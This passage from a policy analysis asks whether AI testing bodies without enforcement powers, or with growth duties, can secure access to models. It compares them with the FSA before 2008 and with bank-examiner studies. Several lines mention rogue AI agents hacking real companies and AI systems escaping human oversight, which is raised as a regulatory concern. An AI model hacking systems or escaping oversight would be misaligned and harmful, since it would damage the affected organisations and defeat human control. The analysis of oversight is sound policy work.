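### What a testing body can use instead

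On the pyramid, AISI and CAISI have persuasion and a weak version of the warning letter, since they can't threaten a penalty. Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a committee of British MPs took much the same view of AISI, whose work depends on voluntary cooperation, and wanted a separate regulator with legal powers. In the meantime, a testing body has five substitutes for sanctions, some of which developers have much more reason to fear than others.

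Private feedback works well for flaws that are easy to fix. A developer would much rather learn about a weak safeguard from AISI than from a criminal exploiting it, so both AISI and the developer want it fixed. Private feedback is weak when the fix would take months or delay a launch, because the developer can choose to leave the flaw in place.

Publishing test results can drive away a developer's customers, and it requires no new law. It is probably the strongest threat a testing body could make, but someone else usually decides whether the body can publish, as when the Trump administration stopped CAISI's model reports. A body that publishes against a developer's wishes also risks losing access to the developer's next model, so each use makes the threat harder to repeat.

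Advice to ministers worked unusually well in Britain in late 2026. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, read MPs parts of a letter from AISI. Its staff believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, since being in a pro-growth department did not stop AISI's staff from sending an alarming message.

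The letter alone may not have prompted Burnham to act. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised". The passages that Burnham read out also concerned the whole industry, and it is easier to tell a minister that AI is dangerous than that one named company's next product is. Developers then received another request, in which Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

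Referral means passing a finding to an agency that does have powers. British regulators' handling of Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the UK, suggests what it could achieve. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed on 24 November that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, got Meta to agree to voluntary monitoring and reporting as the product develops. Both regulators can impose fines but got Meta's cooperation by asking, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected, although Meta may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity at a launch. A referral from AISI would carry the same weight only if the finding fell under an existing law, as misleading terms and misuse of personal data do. A model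 that gives too much help with a biological weapon may break no rule until somebody uses it.

Procurement is the remaining substitute for legal powers. A government can refuse to buy, or buy only from developers that submit to testing. This threat is much less credible with a company that earns nearly all its money elsewhere than with one that badly wants public contracts. Testing bodies also don't make the purchasing decisions. In Britain, the minister responsible for AISI had announced an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. A minister who has presented such a deal as good for growth will be slow to cancel it over a middling test result, even if the evaluators are candid.

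### An illustrative example: whether to share a model

A developer deciding whether to let a testing body examine an unreleased model will share it if

B + S > C

where B is the benefit of the relationship, S is the expected sanction for refusing, and C is the cost of sharing. The cost has a fixed part, k, for staff time and the risk of leaks, and a part that depends on what the evaluators may find:

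C = k + q × D

Here q is the developer's estimate of the chance that the findings will threaten the release, and D is what the developer would lose if they did. All the numbers that follow are invented and are in millions of pounds.

Suppose B is 10, k is 3, D is 200, and S is 0 because the testing body cannot impose sanctions. For a routine model, the developer puts q at 2%. Sharing costs 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than 10, so the developer shares the model. For a model that has worried its own safety team, the developer puts q at 20%. Sharing now costs 3 + 40 = 43, so the developer does not share it. The testing body sees only the routine model, and its record would look good, with many evaluations and few alarming results.

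The developer shares whenever q is below (B + S − k) ÷ D, which makes it easy to compare reforms.

| Case | B | S | D | Developer shares if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 200 | 3.5% |
| Warmer relationship | 15 | 0 | 200 | 6% |
| 40% chance of a £100 million fine for refusing | 10 | 40 | 200 | 23.5% |
| Power to block a release, but none to demand access | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

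The case for growth language is that it makes the relationship with developers warmer. If developers value the relationship more, they will share some models they would otherwise have withheld, and these will be slightly more worrying than the ones they shared before. That helps, but it is not nearly enough to get developers to share the model at 20%, which requires an expected sanction above 33.

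Reformers could easily overlook the last row. If the testing body can block releases, a developer has more to lose from a bad finding. If access stays voluntary, the developer withholds even routine models from testing, and the body learns less than it did without that power. A government that wants to add stronger enforcement powers should therefore make access compulsory before it does so, or at the same time.

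The example is probably too pessimistic in treating the benefit of the relationship as fixed. A developer that is frightened of its own model may want outside experts more, particularly those with access to classified knowledge about weapons. Refusing access can also hurt a developer even when no law penalizes it. If a testing body announced, for every major release, whether it had examined the model, customers and journalists would draw conclusions about the ones it hadn't. The example also leaves out other governments, which can cut off access whatever the developer wants. The Trump administration did this to testing bodies outside the United States for a time in 2026.

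### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government has tried to add legal force through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it did not design for AI. Since 2018, Britain has required operators of essential services such as water and energy to protect their computer systems. The government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that these operators must manage any risk to those systems, from hacking to power cuts. The bill extends the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raises the penalties, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

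Some parliamentarians wanted to go straight to the strongest powers, at the top of the pyramid. In June, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) proposed "last-resort" powers for the secretary of state in AI emergencies, including those caused by systems that escape human oversight. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September peers were calling for an AI "kill switch".

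On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a more modest offer of amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, which would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, and that only operators that had been attacked might have to report incidents.

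A week later the government did table an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates it to 19 October and describes its purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and industry consultation to follow. Readers of the clause disagree about its scope.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the bill very broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and apply sanctions if they refuse. The bill would reach these companies through supply chains. The UK government says it lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services and impose mandatory cyber requirements on them, so an energy company that relied on an AI model could bring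 the model's developer within the rules.

Miller, in *Cyber security*, read the clause much more narrowly after MPs debated the bill in late November. It allows the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and reporting near misses remains voluntary. Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name an incident that the clause would cover, but he had none ready and suggested he might reply by letter. Miller sells security software for AI agents and so gains from stricter rules, and Smith was arguing against the clause, so both had reasons to stress the feature they disliked. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. At the start of December, IT Pro still described the bill as "upcoming".

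On Miller's reading, the clause gives AISI no new right to see a model before release. It would still make developers slightly more willing to share, because a developer that withheld a model and then had an accident would face an inquiry. If the developer put the chance of that at 10% and the cost at £50 million, the expected sanction would be £5 million, and it would share models up to a q of 6%, the same as with the warmer relationship in the table. Smith's reading would bring Britain closer to a full pyramid.

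Smith objects to such powers because Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Compulsory testing by AISI can't have caused those delays, because there was none. But developers can choose to skip the country, an option missing from the sharing example, so a British sanction can influence a developer only as much as that developer values the British market. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, drew the opposite conclusion in IT Pro and wanted transparency to be a condition of operating in Britain. That would work for developers who value British customers and drive away the rest, and nobody seems to know how many are in each group.

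### American bans and invitations

The US government showed in mid-2026 that it can impose a severe sanction on an AI developer, when the department that houses CAISI placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI's staff had apparently just tested the technology. This arrangement could have been a working enforcement pyramid, with evaluators at the base and a drastic power at the top.

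In Transformer's account, CAISI was peripheral to the decision about access to Anthropic's model. The people who mattered were David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the commerce secretary. Chris Fall, who leads CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the White House's first discussions. But Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Much of this account rests on unnamed sources and on reporting by Politico, and officials may have used CAISI's findings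 more than outsiders could see.

If the account is roughly right, the controls gave CAISI little extra leverage. A sanction supports persuasion only when firms can see which conduct triggers it and which conduct ends it. Here the outcome seems to have depended on who could influence the president. Other developers could as easily have concluded that they should hire better lobbyists as that they should cooperate with evaluators. The speed of the reversal campaign also fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about agencies whose only sanction is drastic.

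Two legislative proposals would fill in some of the middle. A draft House bill would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, though Transformer notes that it wouldn't force them to follow the auditor's recommendations. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would expose companies that build or run AI agents to civil and criminal liability if the agents hack someone, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such liability punishes harm after the event, but it might still encourage a developer to have a worrying model tested if a court would treat refusing a free government test as carelessness.

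The executive order of 2 June called for a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House finished it by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary, even though the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies. The framework covers only hacking and leaves biological and chemical weapons to CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

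A voluntary framework can still put pressure on developers if it sets a public standard that outsiders can hold them to. The White House's AI testing framework did not set one at first. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that when the White House announced the framework's completion on 3 August, it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. If a developer had declined to take part, no one outside the government could have known what it had declined.

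## Financial supervision before 2008

When a body without legal powers achieves little, its lack of powers and its growth language explain the result about equally well. British bank supervision before the 2008 crisis is a better test because the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had most of an enforcement pyramid. It could fine banks, ban their managers and make them hold more capital. The law it worked under also mentioned competitiveness, and ministers wanted the City of London to grow. Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), both supervised by the FSA, collapsed within about a year of each other, and critics of promotional mandates have cited the case ever since.

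### The duty in the 2000 Act

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. The same section listed things to which the FSA "must have regard" while pursuing those objectives, including "the desirability of facilitating innovation in connection with regulated activities" and the desirability of maintaining the UK's competitive position. The list also covered using resources economically, keeping burdens in proportion to their benefits, and the responsibilities of the people who ran the firms.

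The duty to have regard to London's position required the FSA to weigh it before deciding. The FSA could then have imposed an expensive rule and still complied with the Act. The duty was therefore weaker than a promotional mandate, but somewhat stronger than framing because Parliament had put it in a statute.

The Act also gave the regulator no specific objective for financial stability until Parliament added one in 2010, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The regulator's leaders treated stability as part of market confidence, but the law did not require them to look for the risk that several banks might fail together.

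### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that raised much of its money from other financial institutions instead of savers. When those institutions stopped lending in the summer of 2007, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. The FSA's internal auditors then examined how the FSA had supervised Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, and the FSA published a summary of their review in March 2008.

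Moore (2008) reports in *The blame game* that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in that time, none of them in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five took place on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the 2007 part of that period alone. Until February 2007 the teams in charge of Northern Rock were mainly responsible for insurance companies, and three heads of department were responsible for the bank in turn. It was the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme, the list of problems that the FSA expected a firm to fix.

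About 18 months before Northern Rock collapsed, an FSA panel also lengthened the gap between the bank's major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Supervisory teams did not have to give the panel developed financial analysis, so it could not see how far the bank's funding differed from its competitors'.

Most of this was neglect rather than suppression, since staff who meet a bank once in two years have few findings to suppress. The auditors did fault the supervisors for failing to press the bank's managers about weaknesses in its business model as markets changed, which implies that someone had noticed a problem.

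The FSA's leaders treated the Northern Rock case as a failure to carry out a sound policy. After considering the audit, its board confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The FSA also insisted that proper supervision would not necessarily have saved the bank. Varma, in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, thought the published summary might be a somewhat sanitised version of the audit.

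### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The RBS case is stronger evidence against the FSA's policy, because the bank's supervisors mostly followed it. The government eventually put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse. The FSA's review team later concluded that the supervisors had done what the FSA's senior managers expected of them, with one notable exception over the bank's capital position in March 2008, and that those expectations were badly wrong.

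The FSA had only seven people supervising RBS at the start of 2005. It merged the RBS and Barclays teams in February 2007. By that October, as RBS completed its takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the equivalent of four and a half people were supervising a group with more than 200,000 employees in over 50 countries. In June 2011 the team had 23 people.

Staff at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) estimated that they held 511 meetings with the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) between January 2005 and its failure in October 2008, compared with an average of 472 for the largest British retail banking groups. Only 119 of these were part of the planned schedule of meetings with senior managers and heads of control functions, where the average was 204. Much of the rest was probably reactive. The number of meetings is a poor measure of how well the FSA scrutinised the bank, just as the number of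 evaluations is a poor measure of how well an AI model has been tested.

Good relations also earned RBS less scrutiny. In 2006 the FSA introduced a "regulatory dividend", which meant lighter supervision for firms that had sound controls and dealt openly with the regulator. RBS received it in 2006 and 2007, and the number of issues on its risk mitigation programme fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. Supervisors judged the bank's executives largely by how well they engaged with the FSA's current priorities and how committed they seemed to a better relationship, which the review team thought could give false reassurance. Ayres and Braithwaite would also let a cooperative firm move down the pyramid, but only because the regulator knows how the firm behaves. RBS's supervisors partly relied on its cooperation in place of that knowledge.

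In 2005 the FSA's supervisors identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk. They considered capping the bank's commercial lending but decided, in line with the FSA's thinking at the time, that growth was a matter for its executives and board. They asked instead for better stress tests of whether the bank could survive a severe downturn. Progress was slow, but they did not reconsider the cap. They also worried that nobody on the board was challenging the chief executive, and from 2004 to 2007 they asked for private meetings with individual non-executive directors. RBS resisted, and only the chairman and the head of the audit committee met them individually, while the other non-executive directors met them as a group.

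The FSA's approach was at its most passive in RBS's takeover of ABN AMRO. RBS bid for this huge competitor after receiving what amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from it. The law did not require FSA approval, and the FSA did not think the deal was its responsibility. Its October 2007 assessment letter to the RBS board left out the risks of the takeover, which supervisors planned to examine in the second half of 2008, by which time the bank was failing.

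One episode comes closer to what critics of growth language fear. Following its usual practice, the FSA sent a draft of its 2005 assessment letter to the chief executive of RBS before sending the letter to the bank's board. He proposed changes, and the supervisors accepted two that the review team thought they should have refused. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found its dealings with the executives constructive. The other may have weakened the warning about how RBS managed the risks of its corporate lending. His influence came from commenting on a draft, which any firm could do whatever the regulator's statutory duties on competitiveness were.

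### Political pressure for a light touch

Ministers pressed the Financial Services Authority (FSA) for lighter supervision. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. Two days later Tony Blair, the prime minister, said he was concerned that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was impeding innovation and business expansion. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to correct him. To show that the FSA was efficient and proportionate, he told Blair that its team responsible for HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, had only six people. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object to its argument.

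McCarthy's letter is probably the best piece of evidence for the critics. As the FSA's chairman, he understood what the government valued and presented thin supervision as an achievement, though no minister had ordered the FSA to keep its teams small and no bank had asked it to. The review team that examined RBS wrote that if the FSA's leaders had proposed higher capital requirements, caps on balance sheet growth or detailed checks of banks' assets before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints about harm to London's competitiveness.

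That is plausible, but the FSA had no tougher proposal to withdraw under pressure, because it didn't think banks were in danger. The same reviewers interviewed its former non-executive directors and found that they had largely shared the common view that the financial system had become safer.

The FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), which its next chairman, Adair Turner, wrote for the chancellor, attributes the FSA's approach mainly to officials' beliefs that markets usually corrected themselves and that a bank's managers were better placed than a regulator to judge its business risks. Turner called the "light touch" label "somewhat of a caricature" and said the FSA had never used it. *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reports that he was blunter with the House of Commons Treasury Committee, telling MPs that the political pressure had been real and that the light touch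 had been a mistake.

These accounts come from the regulator itself, and political pressure was a convenient excuse for both the regulator and the next government. Mark Hoban, a Conservative Treasury minister, quoted the RBS findings in December 2011 to blame his Labour predecessors, and pointed out in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury* that one of them was by then shadow chancellor. But Brown's speech and McCarthy's letter date from 2005, before anyone needed an excuse for the crisis.

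### What supervisors knew

The critics' theory is mostly about findings that officials soften or withhold. The British record contains few of those.

| Problem | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| RBS: risk management of corporate lending | Had a concern and wrote it down | Accepted the chief executive's softer wording |
| RBS: growth in commercial property lending | Identified it as a key risk | Considered a cap, asked for stress-testing instead |
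| RBS: board's challenge to the chief executive | Suspected a weakness | Asked for private meetings, then treated the issue as closed in 2006 |
| RBS: reporting and risk systems in its investment bank | Did not know | A planning panel decided in April 2007 that risk management was not a priority for the review |
| RBS: reliance on short-term borrowing | Knew little before the crisis | Gave the subject low priority for all banks |
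| Northern Rock: reliance on wholesale markets | Knew in part | Did no developed analysis and did not press the managers |

Only the corporate lending warning is a softened finding. The supervisors had concerns about property lending and the board but chose a mild response. They hardly looked for the remaining three problems, one of which, short-term borrowing, brought down both banks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem fits the FSA's supervision before 2008 much better than Laffont and Tirole's theory, in which officials hide what they have found. The same FSA teams had to check that banks were sound and that they treated customers fairly. Customer treatment had a named programme, deadlines in 2008 and a string of recent scandals behind it, while banks seemed sound as long as the economy was calm. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics discussed by the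 FSA's board concerned the soundness of banks, as did only one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports to the board.

Consumer protection, which is also oversight, therefore drew supervisors' attention away from the banks' finances. Competitiveness may have kept the total number of supervisors low, but it did not take up their time. An AI testing body with no duty to promote anything could be distracted in the same way if, for example, ministers often asked for reports on criminal misuse and seldom asked about loss of control.

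### American thrift supervision

The United States has a clearer example of officials who found problems and let them continue. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the US Treasury, supervised savings institutions and was funded by the fees they paid. The largest was Washington Mutual. OTS examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's mortgage lending and controls, but Senate investigators later found that the agency had seldom forced it to correct the problems. The bank failed in September 2008.

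Large American lenders could also choose their supervisor, to a degree. Shortly before the crisis, Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, changed the legal form of its bank, which moved the bank's supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the OTS. An agency that was strict with a big lender could lose the lender and its fees to another agency.

Fees alone cannot explain the leniency, since the OCC and the FSA also charged the firms they supervised. British banks, however, had no rival domestic regulator to move to. The leniency seems to have come from combining fees with the freedom to switch regulators, and this would have happened without any duty to promote the industry. The OTS did list encouraging a competitive industry in its mission statement, but that gave its officials much less reason to hold back than the prospect of losing their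 largest fee payers.

AISI and CAISI do not depend on developers' fees, but a developer can stop cooperating with them as easily as Countrywide changed supervisors. In that respect, they resemble the OTS more than the FSA.

### Would the FSA have failed without the duty?

Much of the FSA's failure came from outside Britain. International committees had written the rules on how much capital banks needed, and every major regulator believed in them. The FSA's reviewers estimated that, under the stricter definition regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS had core capital of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. A bank like RBS must now hold at least 9.5%. A regulator that ignored competitiveness would probably have applied the same weak rules, as regulators elsewhere did. In April 2006, the International Monetary Fund was still arguing that spreading credit risk among many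 investors had made banks more resilient.

No international standard existed for liquidity, a bank's ability to keep paying out cash when lenders withdraw. The FSA could therefore have tightened its own rules alone, but it decided to give the subject low priority. The competitiveness argument could have had the most effect here, because a purely British rule would have imposed costs on London's banks but not on their foreign competitors. The FSA's board also accepted that going beyond international or European standards was politically impossible.

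Thin staffing is a weaker explanation than it looks. Turner's comparison of supervisors found that a bank on the scale of Citibank had more than 30 OCC examiners on site at any time, with more from other agencies. American examiners read individual loan files. Even after its reforms, the FSA planned for 10 to 20 people on a major British bank and none permanently on site. Yet the American system had prevented bank failures no better than the British one. (Studies that compare examiners statistically, which can hold more constant than a comparison of countries, are a better guide to what strictness achieves.)

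Powers were also scattered. The Bank of England was generally responsible for financial stability, but its governor, Mervyn King, told the same parliamentary hearing as Turner that it had no powers to act. He said he regretted not pressing for more powers, and that he had held back to avoid a turf war with the FSA.

Critics have the most difficulty explaining the countries that did better. Canada's supervisor used a style close to the FSA's, with few examiners per bank and little checking of individual loans. Its statute, much like the British one, required it to protect depositors while having due regard to the need for institutions to compete effectively and take reasonable risks. Turner suggested other reasons for Canada's success. Borrowers with a deposit under 20% had to take out mortgage insurance, and a limit on total borrowing kept Canadian banks from trading as heavily as their rivals.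 Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, made up an estimated 2.5% of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at the 2006 peak. Australia's supervisor also had to balance safety against efficiency and competition, and Australia's large banks came through the crisis well.

Two successful countries are weak evidence, and early judgements of success can be wrong. In 2009 Turner listed Spain, which had intensive supervision, among the countries that had suffered less, but by 2012 Spanish savings banks needed a European rescue. The comparison with Britain is also limited because the Canadian and Australian duties concerned firms' freedom to compete with one another, not a financial centre's international standing, which was the part of the British duty that ministers kept raising.

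Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame the wording of the 2000 Act. If Parliament had deleted the reference to competitiveness, Brown and Blair would presumably have made the same speeches and McCarthy would have written the same letter. A shared belief that markets were safe probably caused most of the harm. Political pressure helped to keep the number of supervisors low and the FSA's policy unexamined. This was a modest effect of framing on a regulator that mostly agreed with ministers.

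### Removal in 2012 and return in 2023

After the crisis the government broke up the FSA. The *Financial Services Act 2012* gave the new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) the task of making markets function well, with three narrower objectives: protecting consumers, protecting the integrity of the financial system and promoting competition. The Act dropped the FSA's duty to have regard to Britain's competitive position. A separate body, the Prudential Regulation Authority, took over supervising the soundness of banks. Turner's foreword to the RBS findings presents this separation as the way to keep attention on bank failure in years when nobody expects one. Because the reform removed the competitiveness duty and split up supervision at the same time, Britain's later record cannot show which of the two suspected causes mattered.

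The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 restored competitiveness to the FCA's duties in a stronger form. In 2000 Parliament had asked the regulator to consider competitiveness, but the FCA must now, so far as reasonably possible, act in a way that advances a secondary "competitiveness and growth objective" while it pursues its main objectives. That means facilitating the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly financial services, and its growth in the medium to long term, subject to aligning with international standards.

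| Year of the Act | Status of competitiveness | What the regulator had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | One of several matters to consider | Have regard to it |
| 2012 | Removed | Nothing |
| 2023 | Secondary objective | Advance it, so far as reasonably possible, while pursuing the main objectives |

The 2000 Act required the FSA to consider innovation and competitiveness for more than a decade. The City of London Corporation's *Regulating for growth* ignores this duty when it calls the 2023 Act a "watershed" that for the first time allowed regulators to consider the effect of their rules on growth. The FCA played down the novelty of the change. In *How innovation and regulation in financial services can drive the UK's economic growth*, Mills (2023) welcomed it but told an industry conference that the FCA had always played a significant role in supporting innovation and growth.

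When a House of Lords committee reported on the new objective in June 2025, its main complaints were that the regulators were too risk-averse and too slow and costly to deal with. Multitask theory predicts these complaints, whether or not they are justified, because firms know how many weeks they wait for an authorisation and will tell Parliament, while nobody can count the bank failures that a cautious supervisor prevented.

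The new objective has not yet been through a banking crisis, and good reviews in calm years are poor evidence of how well supervision works. In April 2007 the National Audit Office, which checks public bodies for Parliament, reviewed the FSA favourably. Ed Balls, then a Treasury minister, said the findings showed that the FSA was "a world leader in a number of areas", and that this could only be good for the competitiveness of British finance. Less than five months later, Northern Rock needed its emergency loan.

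## Studies comparing regulators and inspectors

The FSA had a competitiveness duty, thin staffing and faith in markets at the same time, so its record cannot show how much harm each did. Comparing many agencies, or two groups of officials who inspect the same firms, can separate such causes better.

### American agencies with several jobs

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a public policy professor at George Washington University, tested the common belief that regulators with other duties regulate badly. He used a statistical analysis, a case study of offshore drilling and a formal theoretical discussion.

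His statistical work mostly supports the critics of promotional mandates. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) covers a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those running more programmes performed worse. The main reason seems to be that they more often had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or firms. CAISI is in this position because it must both test American developers and defend them abroad.

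These results describe agencies with many programmes of all kinds, not agencies with a duty to promote an industry. Politicians may also give extra jobs to agencies that are already struggling, or give the hardest problems to large agencies with many programmes. A comparison of existing agencies can't fully rule out either possibility.

Carrigan's theoretical work is less favourable to the critics. In his model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), an agency still does worse when its staff don't know which goal comes first. But the work behind the two goals may need coordination, which is harder if the agency is split, and in the model coordination matters most where the ambiguity does most damage. Officials choosing which areas of seabed to lease for drilling, for example, need to know what safety inspectors have learned about drilling there. Similarly, a body that writes AI testing standards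 needs evaluators who have tried to test real models. Carrigan therefore concluded that combining a regulatory mission with a competing one can sometimes be better than separating them.

Carrigan's case study concerns the Minerals Management Service, the part of the US Interior Department that leased the seabed, collected royalties on the oil and regulated rig safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people blamed the agency's interest in revenue. Carrigan thought no single cause was enough, and attributed the performance of such agencies to their operations, organisation, politics and environment together.

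The agency's history gives that view some support. Its royalty collectors, who worked mostly in Colorado, were separate from the rig inspectors on the Gulf coast. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted more domestic oil for decades, and a pure safety agency would have felt that pressure too. The Interior Department's inspector general also found that staff in one Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil companies, which can happen even in an agency with a single mission.

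### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision offers a cleaner comparison. Since the mid-1990s, state examiners have alternated with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), in examining most state-chartered banks. Examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. State and federal examiners apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses these rotations from 1996 to 2010. Because they follow a fixed schedule, federal examiners do not come more often when a bank is in trouble, and the study can compare state and federal examinations of the same bank.

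Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the usual standard deviation in a bank's own ratings. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

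During periods of federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. They did not lend less, at least in the short run, which is evidence against the idea that strict supervision necessarily slows growth. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so the real difference in strictness is probably larger than the ratings show.

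Agarwal and colleagues found several signs that federal examiners were not needlessly harsh. States with the widest gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government money they had received in the 2008 crisis. Individual banks whose federal ratings were worse than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual were about 40% more likely to become "problem banks" later. These are correlations, and the team accepted that the best number of problem banks isn't zero, because some risk-taking is useful.

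The reasons for state leniency are directly relevant to growth language. The local economy had the strongest influence. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider where state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider where house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State supervisors seem to have been easier on banks when local jobs were at risk, which is also when the banks most needed watching. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

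This is good evidence that officials who care about an economy can become lenient without pressure from the firms they oversee. It fits the critics' view of ministers better than their view of industry. It also suggests that a growth duty would do the most harm in a downturn, or when a government fears losing a technological race.

#### Moves into industry and fees

Simple versions of capture theory predict that officials who hope for a job in the industry will go easy on it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by using CVs from a networking website to calculate the share of former examiners in each state who had moved to private finance. States with a larger share were stricter. A difference of one standard deviation in the share was associated with a difference of about 25% in the gap between state and federal ratings. Measures of public corruption in each state explained none of the gap.

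Agarwal and colleagues thought that banks hire good examiners, so a high share of exits shows that a state has good examiners. Banks could also be hiring strict examiners because they know how other strict examiners think, in which case the prospect of a bank job would reward strictness. Either way, the evidence is thin because it relies on people who post their careers online and on state averages, which are a poor guide to how any one examiner acted while discussing a job with a bank. The team's view had also shifted, as an earlier version of the paper (Agarwal et al., 2012) had suggested that capture could explain some of the differences between states.

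Many of a testing body's staff will probably end up working for AI developers. The bank study is a reason not to assume this makes them lenient. Banning such moves could even deprive a testing body of the people best able to find problems.

The effect of fees is harder to assess. States fund their examinations by charging banks in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for theirs. The team had no figures for the fees each bank paid, so it used the bank's size instead. State examiners were about 30% more lenient toward a bank one standard deviation larger. Fees could explain this, but large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand, and can more easily move to another regulator.

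The rotation covers only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2, so the study provides the least evidence about banks already in trouble. However, Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told American Banker for *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that the results hold when weaker banks are included. The rotation also excludes the largest banks, which have national charters or too many assets to qualify.

*Supranational supervision*, a European study, found something similar among larger banks. It compares loans to the same firm from banks under the central European supervisor and banks under national supervisors. Local supervisors gave larger banks preferential treatment, which the central supervisor ended by requiring more capital. But central supervision had drawbacks that the American study didn't find. Banks' risk models became less informative, some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks,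 and firms that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment. Strict supervision may therefore reduce growth somewhat, and supervisors who are farther from firms may know less about them.

### The Gujarat auditor trial

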